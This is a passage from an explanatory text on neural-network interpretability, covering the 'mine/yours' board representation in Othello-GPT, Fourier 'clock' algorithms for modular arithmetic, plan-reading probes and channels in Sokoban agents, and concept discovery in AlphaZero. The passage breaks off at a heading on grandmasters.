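The SmartVault is a thought experiment, but researchers have found small ontology mismatches in real networks and resolved some of them. Two early cases involve a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and a network that learned modular addition. In both cases, the researchers had all the weights and activations and could work out the true answer for every input. They still misread the first network until they changed the question they were asking, and other researchers later misread a network very similar to the second.

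### A board in black and white

Othello is played with black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A player must place each new disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next square played from only the sequence of previous ones. Nobody gave it the rules or a description of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training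 game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. At the best layer, linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer between the activations and the answer, got only 1.7% wrong (25.4% on an untrained network). Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, and that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

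The researchers also tested whether the network used the board state encoded in its activations. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a changed disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves missed), compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

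### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" one move later, even though the disc has not changed.

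With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. In the same comparison, linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75.0%, while nonlinear ones reached 98.7%. The new directions also worked for steering: adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer changed a disc's owner with 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without intervention. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc with 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

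The network's choice makes sense in hindsight, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when the discs are labelled mine and yours, but needs two versions when they are labelled black and white. Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They also pointed out that whether a representation is linear depends on the concept. A neuron in a physics model that held the square of a distance would represent distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravitation uses squared distance.

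### What a nonlinear probe adds

A two-bit toy version shows what went wrong. Let $c$ be 1 if a disc is black and 0 if it is white, and let $t$ be 1 if it is black's turn and 0 if it is white's. All four combinations are equally likely. The network stores only $m$, which is 1 if $c = t$, meaning that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine").

| Disc | Turn | Stored bit $m$ |
|---|---|---|
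| black ($c=1$) | black ($t=1$) | 1 |
| black ($c=1$) | white ($t=0$) | 0 |
| white ($c=0$) | black ($t=1$) | 0 |
| white ($c=0$) | white ($t=0$) | 1 |

Whether $m$ is 1 or 0, the disc is equally likely to be black or white. A probe that predicts colour from $m$ alone is therefore right 50% of the time, however complicated it is, while a probe that predicts "mine" from $m$ is always right.

A real network also has information about whose turn it is, because the players nearly always alternate. Suppose the probe can read $t$ as well as $m$. Colour can now be worked out, since the disc is black exactly when $m=t$, but a linear probe still can't do it. Such a probe computes a score $w_1 m + w_2 t + b$ and answers "black" if the score is positive. To get all four cases right it would need

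$$b > 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 + b > 0, \quad w_1 + b < 0, \quad w_2 + b < 0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, and adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$. Both cannot hold, so the probe gets at least one case in four wrong. (The resemblance to the 75% in Othello is a coincidence, because the Othello figure includes empty squares.)

A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can compute

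$$\hat{c} = 1 - \max(0,\, m - t) - \max(0,\, t - m),$$

which is 1 when $m$ and $t$ match and 0 otherwise. It is always right about the colour, but the comparison of $m$ with $t$ takes place inside the probe, and the network may never make it. The formula also works in reverse. If the network stored $c$ and $t$, the same probe would recover $m$ perfectly. Its success shows that the information is available, but not which of the two concepts the network computes with.

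A successful linear probe is much more informative to an auditor than a failed one, because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so a later layer could read off the concept as the probe does. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a failed probe weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that the concept is not linearly decodable where the researchers looked.

Researchers knew before Othello-GPT that a nonlinear probe might compute an answer itself instead of reading it from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced control tasks, which only the probe can learn, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that nonlinear probes tended to do well on them. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still raises the possibility that the probe computed the Othello board and the model did not. The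 same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which is good evidence against the strongest version of this worry, because it shows that the probe could not reconstruct the board from just any record of the moves. But the probe could still have done the last step, comparing ownership with whose turn it was.

The intervention by Li and colleagues showed that the network used information about the edited square, but this result also fit both descriptions. The turn is fixed at any one moment, so changing a disc from black to white also changes whether it is mine or yours.

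### What later work changed about Othello-GPT

The mine-and-yours result has held up, but the evidence for a board in black and white now looks weaker. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that uses who placed each disc but doesn't compute which discs flip. This baseline gets 80% of squares right, while a linear black-and-white probe on the network gets 74%, so that probe gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. Garg's nonlinear probe reached 89%. For mine and yours, the linear probe reached 99% against a baseline of 81%, so the network must be tracking flips.

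"Mine" and "yours" may not fully describe the network's terms. The linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, recovered nearly the same directions by combining one list of numbers per square with one per state. Their probe reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters. Neighbouring squares tended to have similar lists, although the researchers had not given the probe a map of the board. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network uses these lists, and they acknowledge that their method requires knowing in advance what structure to look for.

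Successful steering is weak evidence that a direction is the right one. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on more than one version of Othello's rules and fitted separate board probes for each. Probes fitted to one version steered the model on another almost as well as the correct probes, even where the two sets of directions were only moderately similar.

The board also doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggested that simpler methods may be enough when few squares are empty. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives illegal moves rises to 7.1% near the end of a game. It also cites a result that a version trained on championship games could predict a move after one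 opening but reject it after another that led to the same board.

SAEs need no labels, but they have had mixed success in recovering the Othello board. A 2024 report cited by Cao and colleagues found only 9 of 180 board-state features with SAEs, while Cao and colleagues could decode the board from SAEs of their own. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the SAE and on how researchers look for the board in it.

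### Addition as rotation

Adding modulo 113 means adding and then subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer network to do this on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised the training pairs, then much later, and quite suddenly, began to get the others right, a delayed jump called grokking.

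The network places each number on a circle with 113 positions, like the hours on a clock, and adds by rotating. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The number $a$ then has the angle $\theta_a = w_k a$, and $b$ has the angle $\theta_b = w_k b$. The network converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of their angles, then combines them by the identities

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

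$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

The wrapping at 113 needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point. For each possible answer $c$, with the angle $\theta_c = w_k c$, the network then computes

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c,$$

which has its maximum value of 1 when $c$ is correct.

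A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At $k=1$, an answer wrong by one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network studied in most detail adds the results from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer next to it about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm by studying the network, rather than starting with it as a hypothesis. One of them, Tom Lieberum, noticed early on that patterns inside the network repeated at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. The standard tool for studying such patterns is a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. The team applied one to the matrix that turns input numbers into activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any substantial size, and later parts of the network used five of these.

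They next examined the matrix that maps the network's 512 neurons to its answers. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it almost completely. When they measured the neurons' activations along these directions, they got the products of sines and cosines in the identities above. A single sine or cosine of $\theta_a+\theta_b$ accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance along each direction. Finally, they checked each neuron and found that 433 of the 512 followed a simple formula in a single frequency.

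Ablation, which means removing part of a computation to see what depends on it, gave the causal evidence. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network much worse. Deleting everything else improved it:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the outputs | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 0.00000012 |
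| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing all 113 answers with equal probability would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network without the ten directions performed worse than guessing.

Here the researchers could infer the concepts from the weights, without first proposing "frequency 42" and collecting labels for it, as a probe would require. But they had to recognise that the patterns were waves, and they already had a mathematical tool for analysing waves, the Fourier transform.

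### Clocks, pizzas and multiplication

Earlier researchers had applied the same Fourier transform to networks that multiply modulo a prime, and reported that these networks used all the frequencies, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For instance, 9 × 27 is $3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5$, which equals 17 modulo 113.

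With the numbers in their usual order, none of the network's 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. When Nguyen listed the numbers by exponent instead, using the same network and activations, 496 of the neurons were each tuned to a single frequency, and only four frequencies mattered. Nguyen found the pattern for ten primes and in about 80% of training runs from different random starting points, though the paper reports no ablations like those for addition.

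The account of addition has changed too. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described networks that use a different method from the rotating "clock". A "pizza" network averages the two points on the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi(a-b)}{p}\right)\left[\cos\tfrac{\pi(a+b)}{p},\ \sin\tfrac{\pi(a+b)}{p}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$, $p$ is the modulus, and the frequency is 1. The direction of the average still depends on $a+b$, but its length depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Changing the training settings can produce either method, and one network can contain both.

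A good numerical fit does not always distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formulas explain 81% of the variance in artificial pizza outputs, and vice versa. An auditor who tried only one set of formulas could explain most of the variance with the wrong algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, the neurons at each frequency narrow the answer down to a group of candidates, and the groups for different frequencies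 overlap most strongly at the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues found this in networks of several designs and depths. If they are right, the clock was an accurate description of one network but too detailed to describe what such networks have in common.

### What carries over to plans

Neither case involves a plan, because neither network has to represent a future outcome to choose a present action. Othello-GPT learned from random games and represents the current board to predict which moves are legal, and the arithmetic network computes a single sum.

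The difficulty with labels could still arise for a plan. Suppose the delivery van's computer stored its next turn as left or right, along with the direction the van was facing. An inspector who trained a linear probe for "will turn north" could fail even though the computer had stored the turn, just as the probes for black failed. Researchers who look for plans in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban face the same risk, because they too have to choose which planning concepts to probe for.

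In both cases, however, people already had the concepts they needed. "Mine" combines two things that every Othello player knows, and mathematicians had used Fourier transforms and exponents modulo a prime long before neural networks. These cases are therefore evidence that auditors can overlook a representation they have the concepts to describe, but not evidence about concepts that nobody has.

These interpretations were also unusually easy to check. Once someone thinks of labelling Othello discs as "mine" or "yours", a short program can label every disc, and the researchers could run the modular addition network on every possible input. An auditor looking for a plan in a large model can try only a tiny fraction of its inputs and may have no independent record of what the model was planning. Even for a one-layer network that only did modular addition, Nanda and colleagues needed a great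 deal of manual work, and they thought larger models would require automated methods.

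## Sokoban: finding a plan by guessing its concepts

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Good play takes foresight, so a network that plays well is a natural place to look for a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a plan in such a network by guessing which concepts it might plan with and then testing the guess.

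### The network

They trained their network by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards. The network played on 8×8 boards with four boxes and four targets. It gained points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a puzzle, and lost a little with every move. The training was "model-free", meaning they gave the network no model of the game's rules and no procedure for searching through moves. After 250 million moves, it solved 97.3% of puzzles it had not seen before.

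Each of the network's three layers has a memory, called the cell state, which is an 8×8 grid with 32 numbers at every position. The same small set of weights updates each position from its neighbours, and each position also receives a summary of the whole grid. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick.

When researchers force the player to stand still at the start of a puzzle, the network gets extra ticks of computation and solves some puzzles it would otherwise fail. Planning could explain this, but a network following elaborate rules of thumb might also benefit from the extra computation.

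### Two concepts for every square

In Sokoban, what happens to a square depends only on the squares next to it. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, using two concepts:

- **Agent Approach Direction** is the direction in which the player will next step onto the square.
- **Box Push Direction** is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square.

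Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose the player stands just left of a box and pushes it two squares to the right, onto a target. Both concepts are "right" on the box's starting square and on the square after it. Both are "never" on the target, provided nothing else happens there later.

The labels depend on what the network does next, so nobody can assign them just by looking at the board. The researchers let the network play each puzzle to the end and then labelled the earlier positions. Unlike the owner of the SmartVault, they could always find out what had happened. But the labels record what the network did, which may differ from what it was planning at the time. If the network planned one route and then switched to another, a probe that correctly read the first plan would get a lower score.

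### The probes

The smallest probes, called 1×1 probes, are linear and read only the 32 numbers at one position of one layer. For each value $k$ of a concept, a probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, and predicts the value whose weighted sum is highest. With five values, a 1×1 probe has 160 weights. The 3×3 probes also read the eight surrounding positions and have 1,440 weights. For comparison, the researchers trained baseline probes of both sizes on the board itself instead of the network's activations.

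Most squares on most boards have the value "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" could be right most of the time. The researchers therefore scored each value separately. For "left", for example, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's "left" predictions that were correct, and recall $R$ is the share of true "left" squares that it identified. The F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, and the macro F1 is the average F1 over all five values. A probe that always predicted "never" could not have a macro F1 above 0.2.

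| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent Approach Direction, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box Push Direction, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The wider view roughly doubled the baseline's score but added much less to the probes on the network. Most of the information about a square is therefore at that square's own position in the cell state, as the researchers had guessed. The 1×1 baseline is a weak comparison because it receives only the contents of one square, while the network's activations at that position already depend on the rest of the board. Beating it shows only that the network has computed something about the square's future.

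### Watching the plan change

The researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows. The arrows tended to form paths from particular boxes to particular targets, and they often showed a complete solution early in a puzzle. The player's path had more mistakes than the boxes' paths, mainly where the player was walking without pushing anything. Later moves nearly always corrected the mistakes, so some of them may have been routes the network considered and dropped.

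Drawing the arrows after every tick showed how the paths developed. They grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met, and several could grow in the same tick. In one puzzle, the first arrows took a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. That route would have failed because the box would have blocked the corridor, so the player couldn't have got behind it to push it sideways. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. In another puzzle, two paths first led to the same target, and then one moved to a different one.

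These are chosen examples, mostly from boards the researchers designed to be easy to read, but measurements over many puzzles support them. On average across 1,000 puzzles, when the player had to stand still for five moves, the arrows became steadily better at predicting the rest of the game over the 15 extra ticks. The researchers also built puzzles in which the obvious first push would seal off a corridor with another box at the far end. The network needed more time when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half of the puzzles, it needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but three moves of standing still when it was 14 squares long. A path that grew back from the far end a little at a time would produce this pattern.

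When the researchers changed the board partway through a puzzle by adding a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to show a route around it. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows only sometimes switched to it. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops searching.

### Changing the route

To test whether the network used the information, the researchers added a probe's weights $w_k$ to the cell state at a chosen position, much as in the Othello work. This should make the network treat that square as having the value $k$. They designed 25 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 25 in which one box had a short and a long route to its target. Rotations and reflections turned these into 200 puzzles of each kind. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The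 researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the whole puzzle by the long route.

| Layer changed | Player's path: probe vectors | Player's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
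| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the probe vectors, and their success rates varied widely. Some of the effect may therefore come from any disturbance to the short route, but the probe vectors succeeded much more often in every layer. After the intervention, the decoded arrows also followed the long route, so the intervention seems to have changed the plan and not just the next move.

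The network could solve another set of 200 puzzles only when it had extra ticks. Adding the right vectors let it solve many of them without the extra ticks.

Probes decoded Box Push Direction best in layer 2, but steering the box worked best in layer 3. In the set of puzzles that the network normally failed, steering the box's direction in layer 2 worked no better than adding random vectors, while steering the player's direction there was very effective.

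### What the researchers supplied

Apart from the network's activations and behaviour, nearly everything in the analysis came from the researchers. They knew the rules of Sokoban, so they could guess that a plan might consist of directions attached to squares. They knew that the network's design preserves the layout of the board, so they knew where to look for information about each square. They assumed that the network represented its concepts linearly, a choice that the Othello work had shown can matter a great deal. They also invented the puzzles with two routes, which only someone who already suspected that the network planned routes would think to build.

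Bush and colleagues believe their method would work for other networks and games, but they say each step depends on assumptions like these. For a network that plays Breakout, in which the player knocks out a wall of bricks with a ball, they suggest probing for which bricks the network will remove over the next ten hits. This is again a concept that someone who knows the game would think of.

### Other guesses

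The researchers also tried several concepts that were coarser than their own or slightly different. The coarser ones left out direction and recorded only whether the player would step onto a square again, or push a box off it again. Probes for these did slightly better than probes for the full concepts, as one would expect for an easier task. An auditor who had started with the coarse concepts would have got an excellent score and a map of the squares that mattered, but no sign that the network also stored directions and no "push right" vector to steer with.

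Another pair reversed the concepts, labelling each square with the direction in which the player would leave it and the direction in which a box would arrive. With 1×1 probes, the scores were moderately lower for the player and slightly lower for boxes. Wherever a path runs straight, the player or box arrives and leaves in the same direction, so a nearly correct guess at the concept gets most of the labels right. A high score alone therefore can't show that the auditor has found the network's own concept.

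The most instructive guess was that the network represents a plan the way people often describe one, as a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right". To test this, the researchers trained probes to predict the network's action up to ten moves ahead. Each probe read a layer's entire cell state and had 64 times as many weights as a 1×1 probe, but beat the baseline only slightly.

This can happen even though the cell state contains the plan. Let $d(s)$ be the stored push direction at square $s$, written as a step to the neighbouring square. A box that starts at $s_0$ moves to $s_1 = s_0 + d(s_0)$ and then to $s_2 = s_1 + d(s_1)$, so the direction of its third push is

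$$d(s_2) = d\big(s_0 + d(s_0) + d(s_0 + d(s_0))\big).$$

Finding it takes three lookups, each depending on the result of the one before. A linear probe reads every position at once and adds up the results, so in general it can't follow such a chain. Another reason, according to Bush and colleagues, is that the arrows often show several paths without making clear which one the player will take first.

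They conclude that the failed probes falsify the hypothesis that the network plans with a list of timed actions. But as with the failed Othello probes, the result on its own shows only that the network does not encode this information linearly. An auditor who had tested only this guess would have had weak evidence that the network was not planning, even though it was.

### Reading the plan without probes

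*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies another Sokoban network of the same design, trained separately. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye and labelled most of them. In a "box right" channel, the number is high on each square from which a box will later move right. They could read the plan from channels like this without training a probe.

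| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box, in one direction | 20 |
| Future path of the player, in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions combined | 29 |
| The player's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

Earlier probing studies had already shown that directions on squares were worth looking for. Many channels were shifted by a square or two from the board, and the pictures lined up only after the researchers corrected for this. A less informed reader might not have got past that problem.

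They then erased what each channel carried over from earlier moves. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the number of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the number by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. They also edited channels to make the network choose a different next action. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for vectors from a box probe. For the player's path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the gap arises because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

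Two boxes may cross the same square at different times and in different directions, but Box Push Direction covers only the next push. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this network also stores the later push, in separate long-term channels that hold it until the earlier one is over and then pass it to the short-term channels. If the network that Bush and colleagues studied does the same, their probes would have shown an accurate but incomplete plan, and no score would have revealed the omission, because the labels also left out the later push.

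The weights show how the plan forms. Some extend a path by one square in the channel's direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker ones turn a path in another direction, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, allowing another route to grow. Where two routes compete at a square, each direction suppresses the others until only the strongest is left. When the researchers deleted the weights that linked two competing directions, both routes stayed active. They also used this account to improve the network. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards (counting the outer walls).

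The network usually chooses shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. The path channels don't store a route's length, so an auditor who searched them for a feature meaning "shorter" would find nothing. The choice depends on how the activations change from tick to tick.

The 21 unlabelled channels belong to the group whose erasure reduced the number of solved puzzles by 10.5%, so they probably matter less to long-range planning than the path channels do. They may hold familiar information in mixtures that are hard to label, or something about Sokoban for which the researchers had no concept.

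### AI agents on the same problem

Human researchers made all of these guesses. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested whether AI agents could make them instead. (Chung also co-wrote the original Sokoban study.) The system it used, Station, is a simulated research community in which language models choose their own projects, run experiments and read one another's papers. For this task, six agents built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worked without internet access or human help.

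Du and Chung gave the agents the game and a trained network, and asked whether such networks form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour. They withheld the original paper's findings, so the agents had to work out which concepts to probe for. But the agents knew the rules of the game and knew to look for a plan. An auditor of a general-purpose model would usually have to discover which of its many behaviours involved a plan, if any did.

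Before the runs, Du and Chung had divided the original paper's results into 11 findings. On average over three runs, Station recovered 8.33 of them, or 75.8%:

| Type of finding | Number of findings | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for the concepts | 4 | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% |
| Interventions | 3 | 60.5% |

The agents therefore had little trouble guessing suitable concepts for this game, but found it harder to use them. They also missed that paths grow from both ends. The scoring may explain part of the shortfall in interventions, because one of the three findings required puzzles with both a short and a long route, as in the original study. An agent that steered the network convincingly in another way would have lost that point.

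Two other AI research systems had the same question and at least as much time for experiments, but recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the findings. Judging by their records, they seem to have chosen unsuitable things to probe for early on and to have been held back by this in everything that followed, just as a human auditor can be by a bad first guess.

Some of the models may have seen the original paper in training, since it appeared in April 2025 and their training data ended between January 2025 and January 2026. Du and Chung reply that the models did not produce most of the findings when asked directly, and that a finding counted only if the agents had experimental evidence for it. The marking seems reliable. A language model did it, and one of the original authors marked six reports without knowing which system had written them and agreed with 64 of its 66 judgements.

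The score measures only how well the agents rediscovered what people had already found. An agent would not have scored higher for identifying a concept that Bush and colleagues had missed. The agents proposed 24 projects outside the original findings, and one of the paper's authors rated three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they dwelt on minor details.

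## Chess: concepts that AlphaZero had and grandmasters lacked

Anyone who knows the rules of Sokoban can think of paths and pushes, so researchers had a fair chance of guessing which concepts the network planned with. Guessing may be harder in chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, and it learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It therefore could not have copied its concepts from people, and it may have some that people lack.

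AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. MCTS uses the network to explore many lines of play, and AlphaZero plays the move that the search favours.

### Human concepts without human games

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the network for concepts that chess players already use. They wrote each concept as a program that takes a position and returns a number. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for king safety, threats and the overall balance of a position. The researchers trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games to predict these numbers from AlphaZero's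 activations.

By the tenth layer, a probe for Stockfish's overall score explained more than 75% of the variance in that score on new positions. The same kind of probe did very badly on early versions of the network, which had played few games. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board itself, so the network had already partly computed them.

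McGrath and colleagues picked out the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. The probe's score was too favourable to White in 12 of them, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search will follow the exchange to the end, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to take the capture into account. The probe had found something close to the human concept, and its errors showed where the two differed.

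Some concepts, mostly to do with pawns, were hard or impossible to predict. McGrath and colleagues also warn that their probes cannot distinguish a human concept from something that usually occurs with it. Many of the concepts they tested are ones a good player would almost have to learn. For example, the network has to identify which pieces it can capture, and it is trained to predict who will win, which is roughly what Stockfish's score estimates. The study therefore shows that a network can learn many human concepts independently, but it doesn't show how much of the network's knowledge those concepts cover.

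### Learning from the lines AlphaZero rejected

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and humans lack. Since nobody could label positions for an unknown concept, they relied on how AlphaZero ranked different lines of play. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, and looked for concepts that guide a whole sequence of moves.

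The researchers took games that AlphaZero had played against itself and kept the positions where two late versions of it chose different moves. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), describes the work in more detail and reports 1,308 games and 3,974 such positions. Both versions were already stronger than the best human players, so the differences between their choices were likely to involve advanced concepts.

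For each position, MCTS provides the line that AlphaZero chose and others that it considered and rated lower. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected one. The researchers looked for the concept vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t \le T.$$

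Here $T$ is the length of the lines, and $v \cdot z$ is a weighted sum of the activations that measures how strongly the concept is present. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the chosen line as in the rejected one. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. The problem is convex, which means that a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall. (Taken literally, the conditions allow a vector of zeros, so a working version has to demand some gap between the two sides.)

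Suppose there are only three activations and the required gap is 1. After one move, the activations in the chosen line exceed those in the rejected line by $(0, 2, -3)$, and after two moves by $(1, 2, 4)$. Only the second activation is higher both times, and the smallest vector that meets the conditions is $(0, 0.5, 0)$.

AlphaZero may also choose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece. For those cases the researchers reversed the inequality. They discarded pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off later, so fewer vectors could fit by accident.

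Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled, including those in the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles sorted by theme. In the four late layers they tested, the vectors for these themes met their conditions in 90% to 92% of new cases. Steering the activations towards a theme's vector could also make AlphaZero solve more of that theme's puzzles, which is evidence that the network used the vector.

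### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many vectors found from AlphaZero's own games would represent familiar concepts or quirks of a single position, so Schut and colleagues required each concept to be teachable to another network. For each concept, they collected positions, called prototypes, in which the vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It trained on some of the prototypes, learning to match the final version's move probabilities, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

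Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The next filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, and the same number from human games. From each set of activations they extracted a list of basis directions, $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's games and $u_i^h$ for human ones, and tested how well the first $k$ of them could rebuild the concept vector:

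$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error left after fitting the concept with the human-game directions, using the best weights $\beta_i$, and the second is the same error for AlphaZero's directions, using the best weights $\gamma_i$. They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

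Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, and people contributed only the positions. A high score therefore means a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could also score high, so the grandmasters' results on the puzzles are stronger evidence of novelty.

### Four grandmasters

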